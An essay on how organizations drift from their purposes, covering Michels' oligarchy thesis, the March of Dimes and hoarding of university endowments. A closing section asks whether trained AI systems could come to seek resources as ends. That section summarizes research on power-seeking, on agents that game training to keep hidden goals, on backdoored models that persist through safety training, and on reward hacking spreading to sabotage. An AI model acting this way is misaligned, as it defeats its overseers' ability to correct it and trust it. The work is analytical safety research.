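The German Social Democratic Party was the world's first socialist party with a million members. The sociologist Robert Michels belonged to it from 1902 to 1907, and *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (Jacobin, 2024) says much of what he wrote about it still seems true. In *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, Michels described how members lose control of such a party. At first its representatives keep their ordinary jobs and get little or no pay. As the party grows, it needs people who understand law and administration, so it hires full-time officials. Ordinary members can no longer follow the details and stop checking them. By then the officials have secure positions to protect, and Michels thought even the most revolutionary party would turn conservative.

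Money contributes to this. New World Encyclopedia's *Robert Michels* explains that once a party has accumulated funds, its leaders can hand out paid jobs. Of the 141 students Michels counted at party training courses in 1910–11, 101 already worked for the labour movement or got a job in it straight afterwards. The other 40 had to go back to manual work.

Michels also noticed that even radical socialists would sooner give up democracy inside the party than weaken the party. They saw organization as the only means to socialism, and so believed it contained "the revolutionary content of the party". That comes close to treating a means as an end, but they still protected the party for what it might achieve. For its officials, the party was also a way to earn a living.

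In 1940 another sociologist, Robert Merton, offered an explanation based on rules. An office works reliably only if its staff follow the rules, so managers train and reward them for doing so. In time the staff become attached to the rules and apply them even when this defeats the rules' purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's plane over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because he had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence by going to Antarctica, even though he went on an American ship with an American expedition. The officials may have cared about the rule for itself or feared trouble if they bent it. Fear would be the motive of a clerk who would gladly have issued the papers once a superior signed an exception.

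Outsiders can change an organization's goals too. The US government created the Tennessee Valley Authority to build dams and develop a poor region. In 1949 Philip Selznick described how it won local support by letting the region's agricultural colleges and their allies among the better-off farmers run its farm programme. It then sided with them against federal agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers, and it gave up a plan to keep wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned. But it went on building dams and selling cheap electricity, so its leaders seem to have sacrificed some of its goals to protect the others.

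An organization drifts from its purpose more easily when nobody can tell whether it is achieving its goal. Warner and Havens (1968) connected goal displacement with such intangible goals in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*. A school can't easily measure whether it produces good citizens, but it can count its pupils and the dollars it raises. Teachers who want to show progress may work on what they can count instead.

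### What should a charity do once it has won?

In the National Archives' *Transcript of Statement on the New National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis* (1937), President Franklin Roosevelt wrote that polio would keep ruining lives unless someone brought it under control and properly treated its after-effects. The foundation opened the following year. According to the charity's own history on the March of Dimes website, the comedian Eddie Cantor asked radio listeners to send dimes to the White House, and the foundation spent the next 17 years funding vaccine research. In 1955 a large trial showed that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked.

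e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes how the foundation now had to decide what to do with the energy and devotion of its thousands of volunteers. The sociologist David Sills had been studying these volunteers for his book *The Volunteers* (1957), and the foundation became the standard example of goal succession. In 1958 it took up birth defects and arthritis. It later dropped arthritis and has since concentrated on the health of mothers and babies. The newspaper article *Beverly Sills Leads Volunteers in March of Dimes Mothers March* describes volunteers going door to door to raise money against birth defects, as they once had against polio.

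The foundation seems to have found a new use for its capacity rather than lost its purpose, much like a woman who has bought her house and starts saving for her sister's children. It had nearly achieved one of Roosevelt's two aims, and the new cause suited its strengths in collecting small donations and paying for medical research.

The foundation's leaders also had jobs and reputations to lose if it closed, so they may have wanted it to survive regardless of what it did. To test this, we would need to know whether they would have handed their volunteers over to another charity that could do more with them. People who were already paralysed also still needed care after 1955. If the foundation neglected them to pay for a more popular campaign, growth had begun to outweigh part of its original purpose.

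The Townsend movement is a more doubtful case. In 1933 Francis Townsend, a California doctor, proposed that the government pay $200 a month to every retired American over 60, on condition that they spend it within the month. His supporters formed thousands of clubs. Congress created Social Security in 1935 instead, and by the early 1950s the movement had lost nearly all its members. Sheldon Messinger, who studied what was left of it, found that card games and dances had become central to the clubs, and that the leaders were selling vitamins to raise money.

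Messinger concluded that the leaders of a declining movement turn from pursuing its mission to keeping the organization going. But Townsend's plan no longer had a realistic chance in Congress, so the members gave up very little by playing cards. They would presumably have been thrilled if Congress had passed the plan. They seem to have kept their old goal while meeting mainly for company, which many may have enjoyed from the start.

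Some organizations do close when they have finished. Freedom to Marry, which campaigned for same-sex marriage in the United States, shut down in early 2016, several months after the Supreme Court made it legal nationwide. Chuck Feeney's foundation also closed as planned after giving away its money. But a clear goal isn't enough to make an organization close, since the polio foundation stayed open after there was a vaccine. Perhaps how much its leaders would have to dismantle matters more. The polio foundation had a national network of volunteers that could be useful for something else, while Freedom to Marry was a much smaller campaign whose staff could take their skills elsewhere.

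### Why do universities hold so much money?

A university's *endowment* is money it invests, usually intending to preserve the original sum and spend only some of the returns. Endowments are a good test of whether accumulated funds become an end, because a university always has teaching and other work it could spend the money on. Hansmann (1990), in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, pointed out that each dollar a university adds to its endowment is a dollar less for current students and research. Harvard's endowment was then $4.2 billion and Yale's was $2.1 billion. Donors' restrictions do not explain all of this saving, because in 1985 the average university was free to spend about a third of its endowment.

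Hansmann argued that fairness to future students, the usual defence of endowments, would favour borrowing at their expense, because they will probably be richer than today's students. He took more seriously the argument that investments grow faster than incomes. Endowments had earned about 4% a year after inflation, while national income per person had grown by about 2%, so a dollar might do more good if it were invested and spent later, even on richer people. But a university also invests in the future when it trains a scientist or buys books for its library, and Hansmann found little sign that universities compared the returns on such spending with the returns on shares.

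Endowments can also serve as reserves. Fisman and Hubbard note in *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments* that nonprofits have no shareholders to absorb their losses, so they need some other protection. Hansmann calculated that Yale's endowment could replace all the university's federal funding for twenty years, or for about eight years using only unrestricted money.

Yale hardly used this cushion. In the 1970s its energy costs rose sharply and its budget stopped growing in real terms, yet from 1971 to 1980 its net withdrawals averaged only 2.2% of the endowment a year, about half the long-run return it expected on its investments. Hansmann acknowledged that the decade is hard to interpret because share prices had fallen, which made it a bad time to sell.

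A third justification for a large endowment is independence. In the eighteenth century, Harvard got 55% of its income from the Massachusetts legislature, which sometimes cut the money when the university resisted its views. Harvard began to build a large endowment after this funding ended. But when federal money became important after the Second World War, Yale let its endowment shrink relative to its budget for three decades. A university worried about government pressure would have increased its endowment relative to its budget.

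Hansmann suspected that some trustees, who oversee a university's finances, had come to see the endowment as an end in itself, and even teaching and research as means to a larger fund. Most trustees come from business. They may be poor judges of a philosophy department, but they understand investments and can compare the size of their endowment with those of other universities. This fits Warner and Havens's point about vague goals well. The word "trustee" may also encourage this view, since it suggests someone whose duty is to keep a sum of money intact.

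Large private foundations may be a clearer example. Most of them preserve their capital, even though few of their founders told them to. Most also have no need to look permanent to attract donors, since they will never receive another large gift.

Hansmann did not claim to have proved that endowments had become ends in themselves. Habit and professors' wish for secure jobs could each explain part of the saving. Donors also like to give to something that lasts. Marginal Revolution's *Why do universities have endowments?* (2011) imagines a university asking its graduates for money to rise seventeen places in the rankings for twenty years "and then fade into obscurity", a request few would find appealing.

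Gilbert and Hrdlicka (2015), in *Why Are University Endowments Large and Risky?*, built a model in which universities choose between investing in their own projects and investing in financial markets. When the model included a legal limit on yearly payouts, it produced endowments about as large and risky as real ones. The size of an endowment is therefore weak evidence that anyone values it for its own sake. How universities respond to losing money is more informative.

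### Do universities protect the endowment or the professors?

In *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2014) studied American doctoral universities. Most universities have a rule for how much to take from the endowment, such as 5% of its average value over the past three years. Suppose the endowment was worth $80 million, $90 million and $100 million in those years. The average is $90 million, so the rule sets this year's payout at $4.5 million, whatever the market does during the year.

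Universities more or less followed their payout rules after good years but paid out less than the rules implied after losses. In an earlier version of the paper, Brown and colleagues (2010) estimated that a 10% loss reduced the payout by about 8% to 11%, or to between $4.0 million and $4.1 million in this example. A university that treated its endowment as a reserve would pay out more in bad times. Universities also didn't consistently draw more from their endowments when they lost government money.

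These cuts reduced the number of professors. When a university's endowment lost an amount equal to 10% of its yearly budget, the university had 2.9% fewer tenured and tenure-track professors that year, and the number fell by another 6.1% the year after. It also employed fewer secretaries and maintenance workers, but the number of administrators did not change. The universities presumably still valued their professors but gave some of them up to protect the endowment, so this looks like a case of an outweighed end.

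The asymmetry came entirely from universities whose endowments were within 10% of their value when the current president took office. Presidents apparently dislike leaving behind a smaller endowment than they inherited. If so, they may care less about the money than about their own records, like the oil tycoon H. L. Hunt, who used money to keep score.

University leaders reply that their institutions should last forever and that donors have restricted much of the money, arguments that Rosen and Sappington (2016) summarize in *The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts*. A university that intends to last forever has good reason to adopt a rule against spending more than its investments earn. But that intention doesn't explain why universities paid out less than their own rules allowed, or why it mattered when the president took office.

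Donor restrictions are a stronger reply. For most of the period, the law in most states barred universities from spending down a restricted gift that had fallen below its original value. Brown and colleagues allowed for this limit and got almost the same results. They also cite the law professor Peter Conti-Brown, who observed that after losses universities typically did not draw more heavily on their unrestricted money, which the limit did not cover. In *Scarcity amidst wealth*, he argued that universities spent too little during the 2008 financial crisis.

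Rosen and Sappington also challenged the finding itself. Brown and colleagues counted any positive return as good news, so by their measure a university that kept all its money in a savings account paying a guaranteed 3% would have good news every year. Three quarters of the returns in their data were positive, many of them small, and the negative ones came mostly from two crashes. Universities might have reacted more strongly to losses simply because the losses were more extreme.

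Rosen and Sappington instead predicted each endowment's value from its values in the two previous years and counted only the difference between the actual and predicted values as a surprise. Across more than 700 universities, payouts responded about equally to good and bad surprises. An unexpected 10% change in an endowment's value changed the next year's payout by about 13% in the same direction.

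This weakens the case that universities in general hoard, but not necessarily the case that universities with doctoral programmes do, since they made up less than a third of this larger group. A university could also respond equally to gains and losses without treating its endowment only as a means. Trustees who spent 5% every year but refused to touch the rest, even to save the university from closing, would still pass Rosen and Sappington's test.

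### The funding cuts of 2025

In 2025 wealthy universities faced the kind of emergency that Hansmann had imagined for Yale. In April the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in grants and contracts to Harvard, whose endowment was worth about $53 billion. Harvard had received nearly $700 million a year in federal research money, so it could have replaced all of it by withdrawing an extra 1.3% of the endowment each year.

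Harvard put up $250 million of its own money to keep research going, borrowed $750 million, and froze hiring. Its endowment grew to almost $57 billion by the end of June. Stanford, with an endowment of nearly $40 billion, cut $140 million from its budget and laid off more than 360 people.

The universities had reasons to be careful, though this looks like hoarding. Donors had restricted about 80% of Harvard's endowment to particular purposes. Much of the money was in investments that are hard to sell quickly, and nobody knew whether the freeze would last months or years. Universities also expected a higher tax on their investment income. Tait's *Revisiting Henry Hansmann* discusses the purpose of endowments at a time when some politicians wanted to raise the rate from 1.4% to 21% for some institutions. In July Congress set a top rate of 8%, starting with tax years that begin in 2026. Universities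 planning for 2026 therefore had to allow for a higher tax as well as lost grants, so further cuts that year would not by themselves show that trustees valued the endowment more than research.

An endowment can also protect a university without being spent. Harvard refused the administration's demands and sued, and a federal judge ruled in September that the freeze was illegal. A poorer university might have given in within weeks. This fits Keynes's motive of independence, because Harvard could refuse thanks to its money. Even so, someone who lost a laboratory job could fairly ask why Harvard needed all $57 billion to do that.

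### Do companies hoard cash?

The same question applies to companies, though their shareholders can demand the money. In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers gain power and pay by running larger firms, so they keep cash they should return to shareholders and spend it on poor projects. In his account, managers want the cash to expand the firm, not for its own sake. Bates, Kahle and Stulz found in 2009 that the average American industrial firm's cash had risen from about 10% of its assets in 1980 to 23% in 2006. They attributed the rise mainly to precaution, because firms' income had become riskier and their research spending had grown. They found no consistent evidence that self-interested managers were responsible.

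### Staff, charters, donors and courts

Organizations can lose a goal in a way that people can't, by replacing their members. Suppose 20 people who care about clean rivers start a charity. Each year four of them leave, and the charity replaces them with skilled fundraisers and accountants. After five years, none of the founders is left and the charity does little for rivers, yet nobody has changed their mind. We can learn little from such cases about how a love of money could change one person's values. The charity can also recover more easily than a person could, because a new director can reread its founding documents and hire people who care about rivers.

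Those documents, called charters, give an organization a written purpose that outlasts its staff, whereas a person saving for a house has nothing similar to hold her to her plan. But as Hansmann notes, a charter only requires a nonprofit to spend its income on its purpose eventually. Trustees can therefore keep postponing the spending without violating the charter, much as a billionaire can keep postponing her plan to give away her fortune.

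Donors are a stronger check on charities that need new gifts every year. The polio foundation depended on public appeals, so it could not have worked on birth defects for long unless people were willing to give money for that. A large endowment weakens this check, because an organization that can fund itself from investments no longer has to persuade donors that its work is worthwhile. Money can therefore make it easier for an organization to drift from its purpose, even if nobody there wants money for its own sake.

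Courts and governments can step in, but they seldom do. In the United States, a court can redirect a charitable gift whose purpose has clearly become impracticable, but Hansmann points out that the few people who can ask for this have little reason to. The law also requires many private foundations, but not universities, to pay out 5% of their assets each year. Governments have sometimes been much harsher. The Chinese state seized the wealth of Buddhist monasteries in 845, and the English crown took over the monasteries in the sixteenth century, partly because people thought they had become too rich for the services they provided.

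It is hard to estimate how often goal displacement happens because scholars tend to study dramatic cases. They are more likely to write about a revolutionary party that turns cautious than a village library that lends books for a hundred years. Organizations that finish their work and close are also easy to overlook, since they leave no staff to interview. To find out how common goal displacement is, researchers would have to choose a large group of organizations when they were founded and follow all of them, including the uneventful ones and those that closed.

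## Would agents that are not human lose their ends in the same way?

An AI system trained by reward could come to pursue a means for its own sake in some of the ways that people and rats do. Some AI researchers expect this to happen with money, computing power and influence. But most experiments on trained models concern the pursuit of high scores, and none shows a system losing an older end because it had started to pursue resources.

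In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, count a program as having a goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain outcomes. This definition covers means as well as final ends, but they add in an endnote that on a strict reading of "consistently", only goals the program pursues even when they serve nothing else would qualify. That strict reading is close to the test with void banknotes, and a program could pass it without feeling anything.

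### Which human mechanisms need a human?

Any agent that stores estimates of what things are worth can keep using them after they are out of date. A person who enjoys spending her savings less than she expected can revise her estimate of what they are worth. Many AI systems stop learning after deployment, so nothing corrects their estimates. Even an agent that keeps learning may learn too late. Ngo and colleagues mention one that learned to chop down trees and felled them all before it could learn to leave some to grow back.

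Agents that are not human also have a limited ability to plan. Samuelson and Swinkels's animals needed a direct taste for food because they misjudged danger, and every agent with limited time and memory needs some shortcuts of this kind. Training can remove a shortcut as well as create one. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent searched a maze for cheese that was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. At first it just moved up and left. Then it learned to head for that corner, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and later it learned to go straight to the cheese. The agent could learn this because the shortcut failed whenever the cheese was not on its way to the corner.

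Emotional attachment depends much more on being human. A man who keeps a newspaper because it reminds him of his daughter's visit must remember the visit and have feelings about it and about her. Fear of scarcity is different, because a program can learn to avoid a penalty without being afraid. Suppose an agent loses points early in training whenever it runs out of computing time, and so learns to reserve twice as much as it needs. If the shortages later end, it won't find out, because it never tries reserving less, just as the dogs kept jumping their hurdle and never stayed to learn that the shocks had stopped.

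Status requires rivals and a wish to rank above them. Training could produce that wish if it rewarded systems for beating one another. Language models might also learn it from human writing, along with attitudes to thrift and heirlooms. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that these models represent the goals of the people whose writing they imitate. Further training may then strengthen such tendencies. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern in which training by reward amplifies what a model was already inclined to do.

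An organization's goals can change when its members are replaced, even if nobody changes their mind, and companies replace AI models too. But a new model often learns from an older one's output, and Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites experiments in which the older model's intentions passed to its successor even after researchers had removed every example of the older model acting on them. An original purpose might therefore survive better than it does in a charity that hires accountants, but an acquired desire for resources might survive better too. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that if a single copy of a model began pursuing an ambitious goal, it might spread that goal to other copies through shared memory.

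### Could training make resources an end?

Ngo and colleagues assume that training tends to produce goals that are consistently correlated with reward, and they observe that many real tasks require resources. A system that practises thousands of such tasks is rewarded for acquiring resources whatever each task is for, so it could learn acquisition as a goal in its own right. For this to matter outside training, the goal must carry over to new situations. They expect that it will, because capable systems learn concepts that apply beyond the cases they practised on.

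To support this, they point out that people evolved to want things that were correlated with leaving descendants, such as social approval. But people never started out with the goal of leaving descendants and then lost it. The analogy therefore supports the claim that a trained system may want something other than what its training was for, but not the further claim that a system that already has its own ends will lose them.

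The same problem affects the best laboratory example. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys, most of which it could not use. The agent resembles a miser, but it may have learned to pursue keys from the start and never had its designers' goal of opening boxes.

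Turner's *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* (2024) argues that people will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably, and that training will strengthen whatever behaviour completes them. Many tasks involve gaining power, so the systems will often be rewarded for gaining it. Turner concludes that there is a decent chance that the parts of the system responsible for gaining power will seek it for the AI's own sake and not just for the user's. Such a system might buy a little extra computing time "just in case", without any larger plan.

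The last step is the doubtful one, because rewarding an agent for gaining power could just as well strengthen a habit of gaining it when it is useful. Turner's argument draws on shard theory, which treats values as products of reinforcement in both people and machines. Quintin Pope, who has worked on the theory, defended the comparison in an interview with AXRP (2023), though he conceded that it fails at some level. The evidence from people is also too weak to support the comparison. Rats will work for a cue after the reward it signals has lost its value, but nobody has shown that years of earning money make people want money for itself.

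The writer Gwern objected that buying spare computing time is ordinary prudence, like taking out insurance. An agent may be wise to keep savings even if it can't say what it would use them for. Gwern added that every agent has to stop deliberating at some point and act, so it hardly matters if some part of it "intrinsically" seeks power. Turner replied that the whole agent would want power, and would not be seeking it as part of a broader plan.

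Both of them could be right about different cases, and it should be possible to tell the cases apart. Suppose an agent runs experiments for a laboratory and can rent a spare machine for $5 a night. There is a 10% chance that another machine will fail, and the spare would then save $100 worth of work, so it is worth $10 on average and renting it is prudent. One evening the experiments are over, the agent knows that no more are coming, and the rental would end at midnight. If the agent rents the spare anyway, insurance can't be the reason, but it may only be following a routine. If the usual supplier were closed and the agent went looking for another, that would be stronger evidence that acquiring the machine had become an end in itself.

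### Would a good planner protect its ends?

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, gave the clearest reason to expect a capable agent to keep its ends. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to improve themselves, work out clearly what their goals are, and resist changes to those goals. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot wants more money so that it can buy chess books and hire tutors. If someone offered to make the robot value money for its own sake, it would refuse, because it would predict that the change would lead it to play less good chess.

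Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments, the best plan for most goals involves gaining power. That result is about power as a means, so it is consistent with Omohundro's robot, which will always need money for chess and therefore has no need to value money for its own sake.

The robot has a settled goal and can see how a change would affect it. An agent in training may have neither a settled goal nor that foresight. Suppose an agent wants to play chess, but its training rewards it for earning money. If it looks only one step ahead, it plays chess and scores badly, and training changes it until it earns money instead. If it looks far ahead and knows that it is in training, it may earn money for now, so that training changes it little, and return to chess afterwards. This second strategy protects the agent's original goal,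 but Ngo and colleagues describe it as a danger because an agent could use it to hide goals that its developers would want to remove.

The defence may not hold. An agent that always earns money in training never needs to act on its reasons for doing so. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that reasoning never used in training may fade, leaving the means as the goal. This resembles Simmel's observation about attention, but a person who stops thinking about the house she is saving for can be reminded of it, while training might entirely remove the agent's connection between money and its purpose. Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that even a well-specified goal may also change gradually after training, when an agent works for a long time without oversight.

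Some evidence points the other way. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who taught language models to behave well when the date suggested they were in training and badly when it suggested they were in use. In the largest models, this pattern often survived later safety training. But the researchers had trained it in deliberately, and what survived may have been a habit triggered by the date rather than a goal.

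Omohundro's argument also applies to whatever goal the agent has when it becomes able to protect one. If the agent came to value money for its own sake while it was still a poor planner, it would later have as much reason to protect that goal as the robot has to protect its goal of playing chess.

### What have trained models done?

The most direct evidence concerns reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes getting reward in ways the designers did not intend from *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what will score well and acts on it. A well-known example of the first is a program that steered a boat in circles because that earned points, though it had no concept of what was scoring it.

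Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 model, using versions from several stages of a training run that did not include safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader, the system that scores its answers, rewards a compact way of writing loops in code, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy used the compact form 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 40 percentage points. A model influenced by neither preference would show no gap.

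The gap tended to grow from the early stages to the late ones. When Højmark and colleagues set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed small. As a check, they tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its graders. Its average gap on this coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish a task. Whether the late version kept such promises depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, much more than it did for the early version. To that extent, the late version was honest as a means to reward, like Aristotle's physician who heals only for the fee. But the early version may have been consistently honest or consistently dishonest, so the comparison doesn't show that the model lost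 an earlier attachment to honesty.

These tests can show that the model puts the grader's wishes above the user's, but not that it has stopped caring about the user. To test that, the researchers would have to tell the model that the grader has no preference and see whether it then does what the user wants. This would work like the nephew's free offer to mend the roof. Højmark and colleagues also note that their definition does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to avoid being changed.

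The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in a replication on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training.

Two theoretical studies suggest that reward-seeking depends on how varied the training is. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for why traits spread in training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. If an agent practises on 1,000 tasks of one kind, a trick specific to that kind can help on all of them. If the tasks are split evenly among 100 kinds, each such trick can help on only ten, but working out what the grader rewards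 helps on all 1,000.

The strategy of acquiring resources could benefit in the same way if it helps with most kinds of task, which would strengthen Ngo and colleagues' argument. But an agent can come to use a strategy in every task and still treat it only as a means.

A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrowed an equation from evolutionary biology to describe this. If *s* measures how strongly an output shows a trait, and *ω* is the factor by which one step of training changes that output's probability, then:

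change in the average trait = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Suppose half of a model's outputs show the trait (*s* = 1) and half do not (*s* = 0). Training makes the outputs with the trait 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.05, so the trait rises from 50% of outputs to 55%. The increase is the same whether the trait caused the higher reward or only accompanied it.

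Soubki and colleagues tested this by giving a small language model multiple-choice sums with a hint from the user. They rewarded only correct answers, but when the hints were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. This resembles the behavior of the agent that collected useless keys. However, a small model that is bad at arithmetic might still follow hints as its best means of finding the answer. The equation also describes only how often a trait appears, not why.

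None of this shows that a model wants resources. Unlike money, which can be saved without limit, a grader's approval lasts for one task and can't be saved or spent on something else. A model that wants full marks on today's task has little reason to accumulate anything once it has them. Ngo and colleagues do cite work in which larger language models with more training from human feedback were more likely to express a desire to acquire resources, and in which models trained to score well in text-based games took the most power-seeking actions. But power helps to win those games, and a stated desire for resources doesn't show whether the model wants them as an end or as a means to something else.

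*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarizes mixed results on whether learning one bad strategy damages a model's other values. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks would also sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people. A later attempt with open models reliably reproduced the cheating, but the wider damage appeared only inconsistently. MacDiarmid and colleagues could also prevent the wider damage by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model can still learn to cheat, so the harm seems to depend partly on how the model interprets what it is doing.

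Training can strengthen other ends too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial behaviour in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of tests, including in areas outside their training, and the gains persisted when people tried to undo them. An agent that practises helping people as often as acquiring things might therefore keep both as ends.

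To test acquisition itself, researchers could start with a model that reliably helps users and train it on tasks where it collects credits to buy the tools it needs. At each stage, they would make the credits worthless and check whether the model still worked to get them. They would also check whether it still helped users when it could do so without spending credits. If it collected worthless credits and still helped those users, it would have gained a new end without losing the old one. If it stopped helping them, researchers could repeat the training without the credits to check whether the extra training alone had the same effect.
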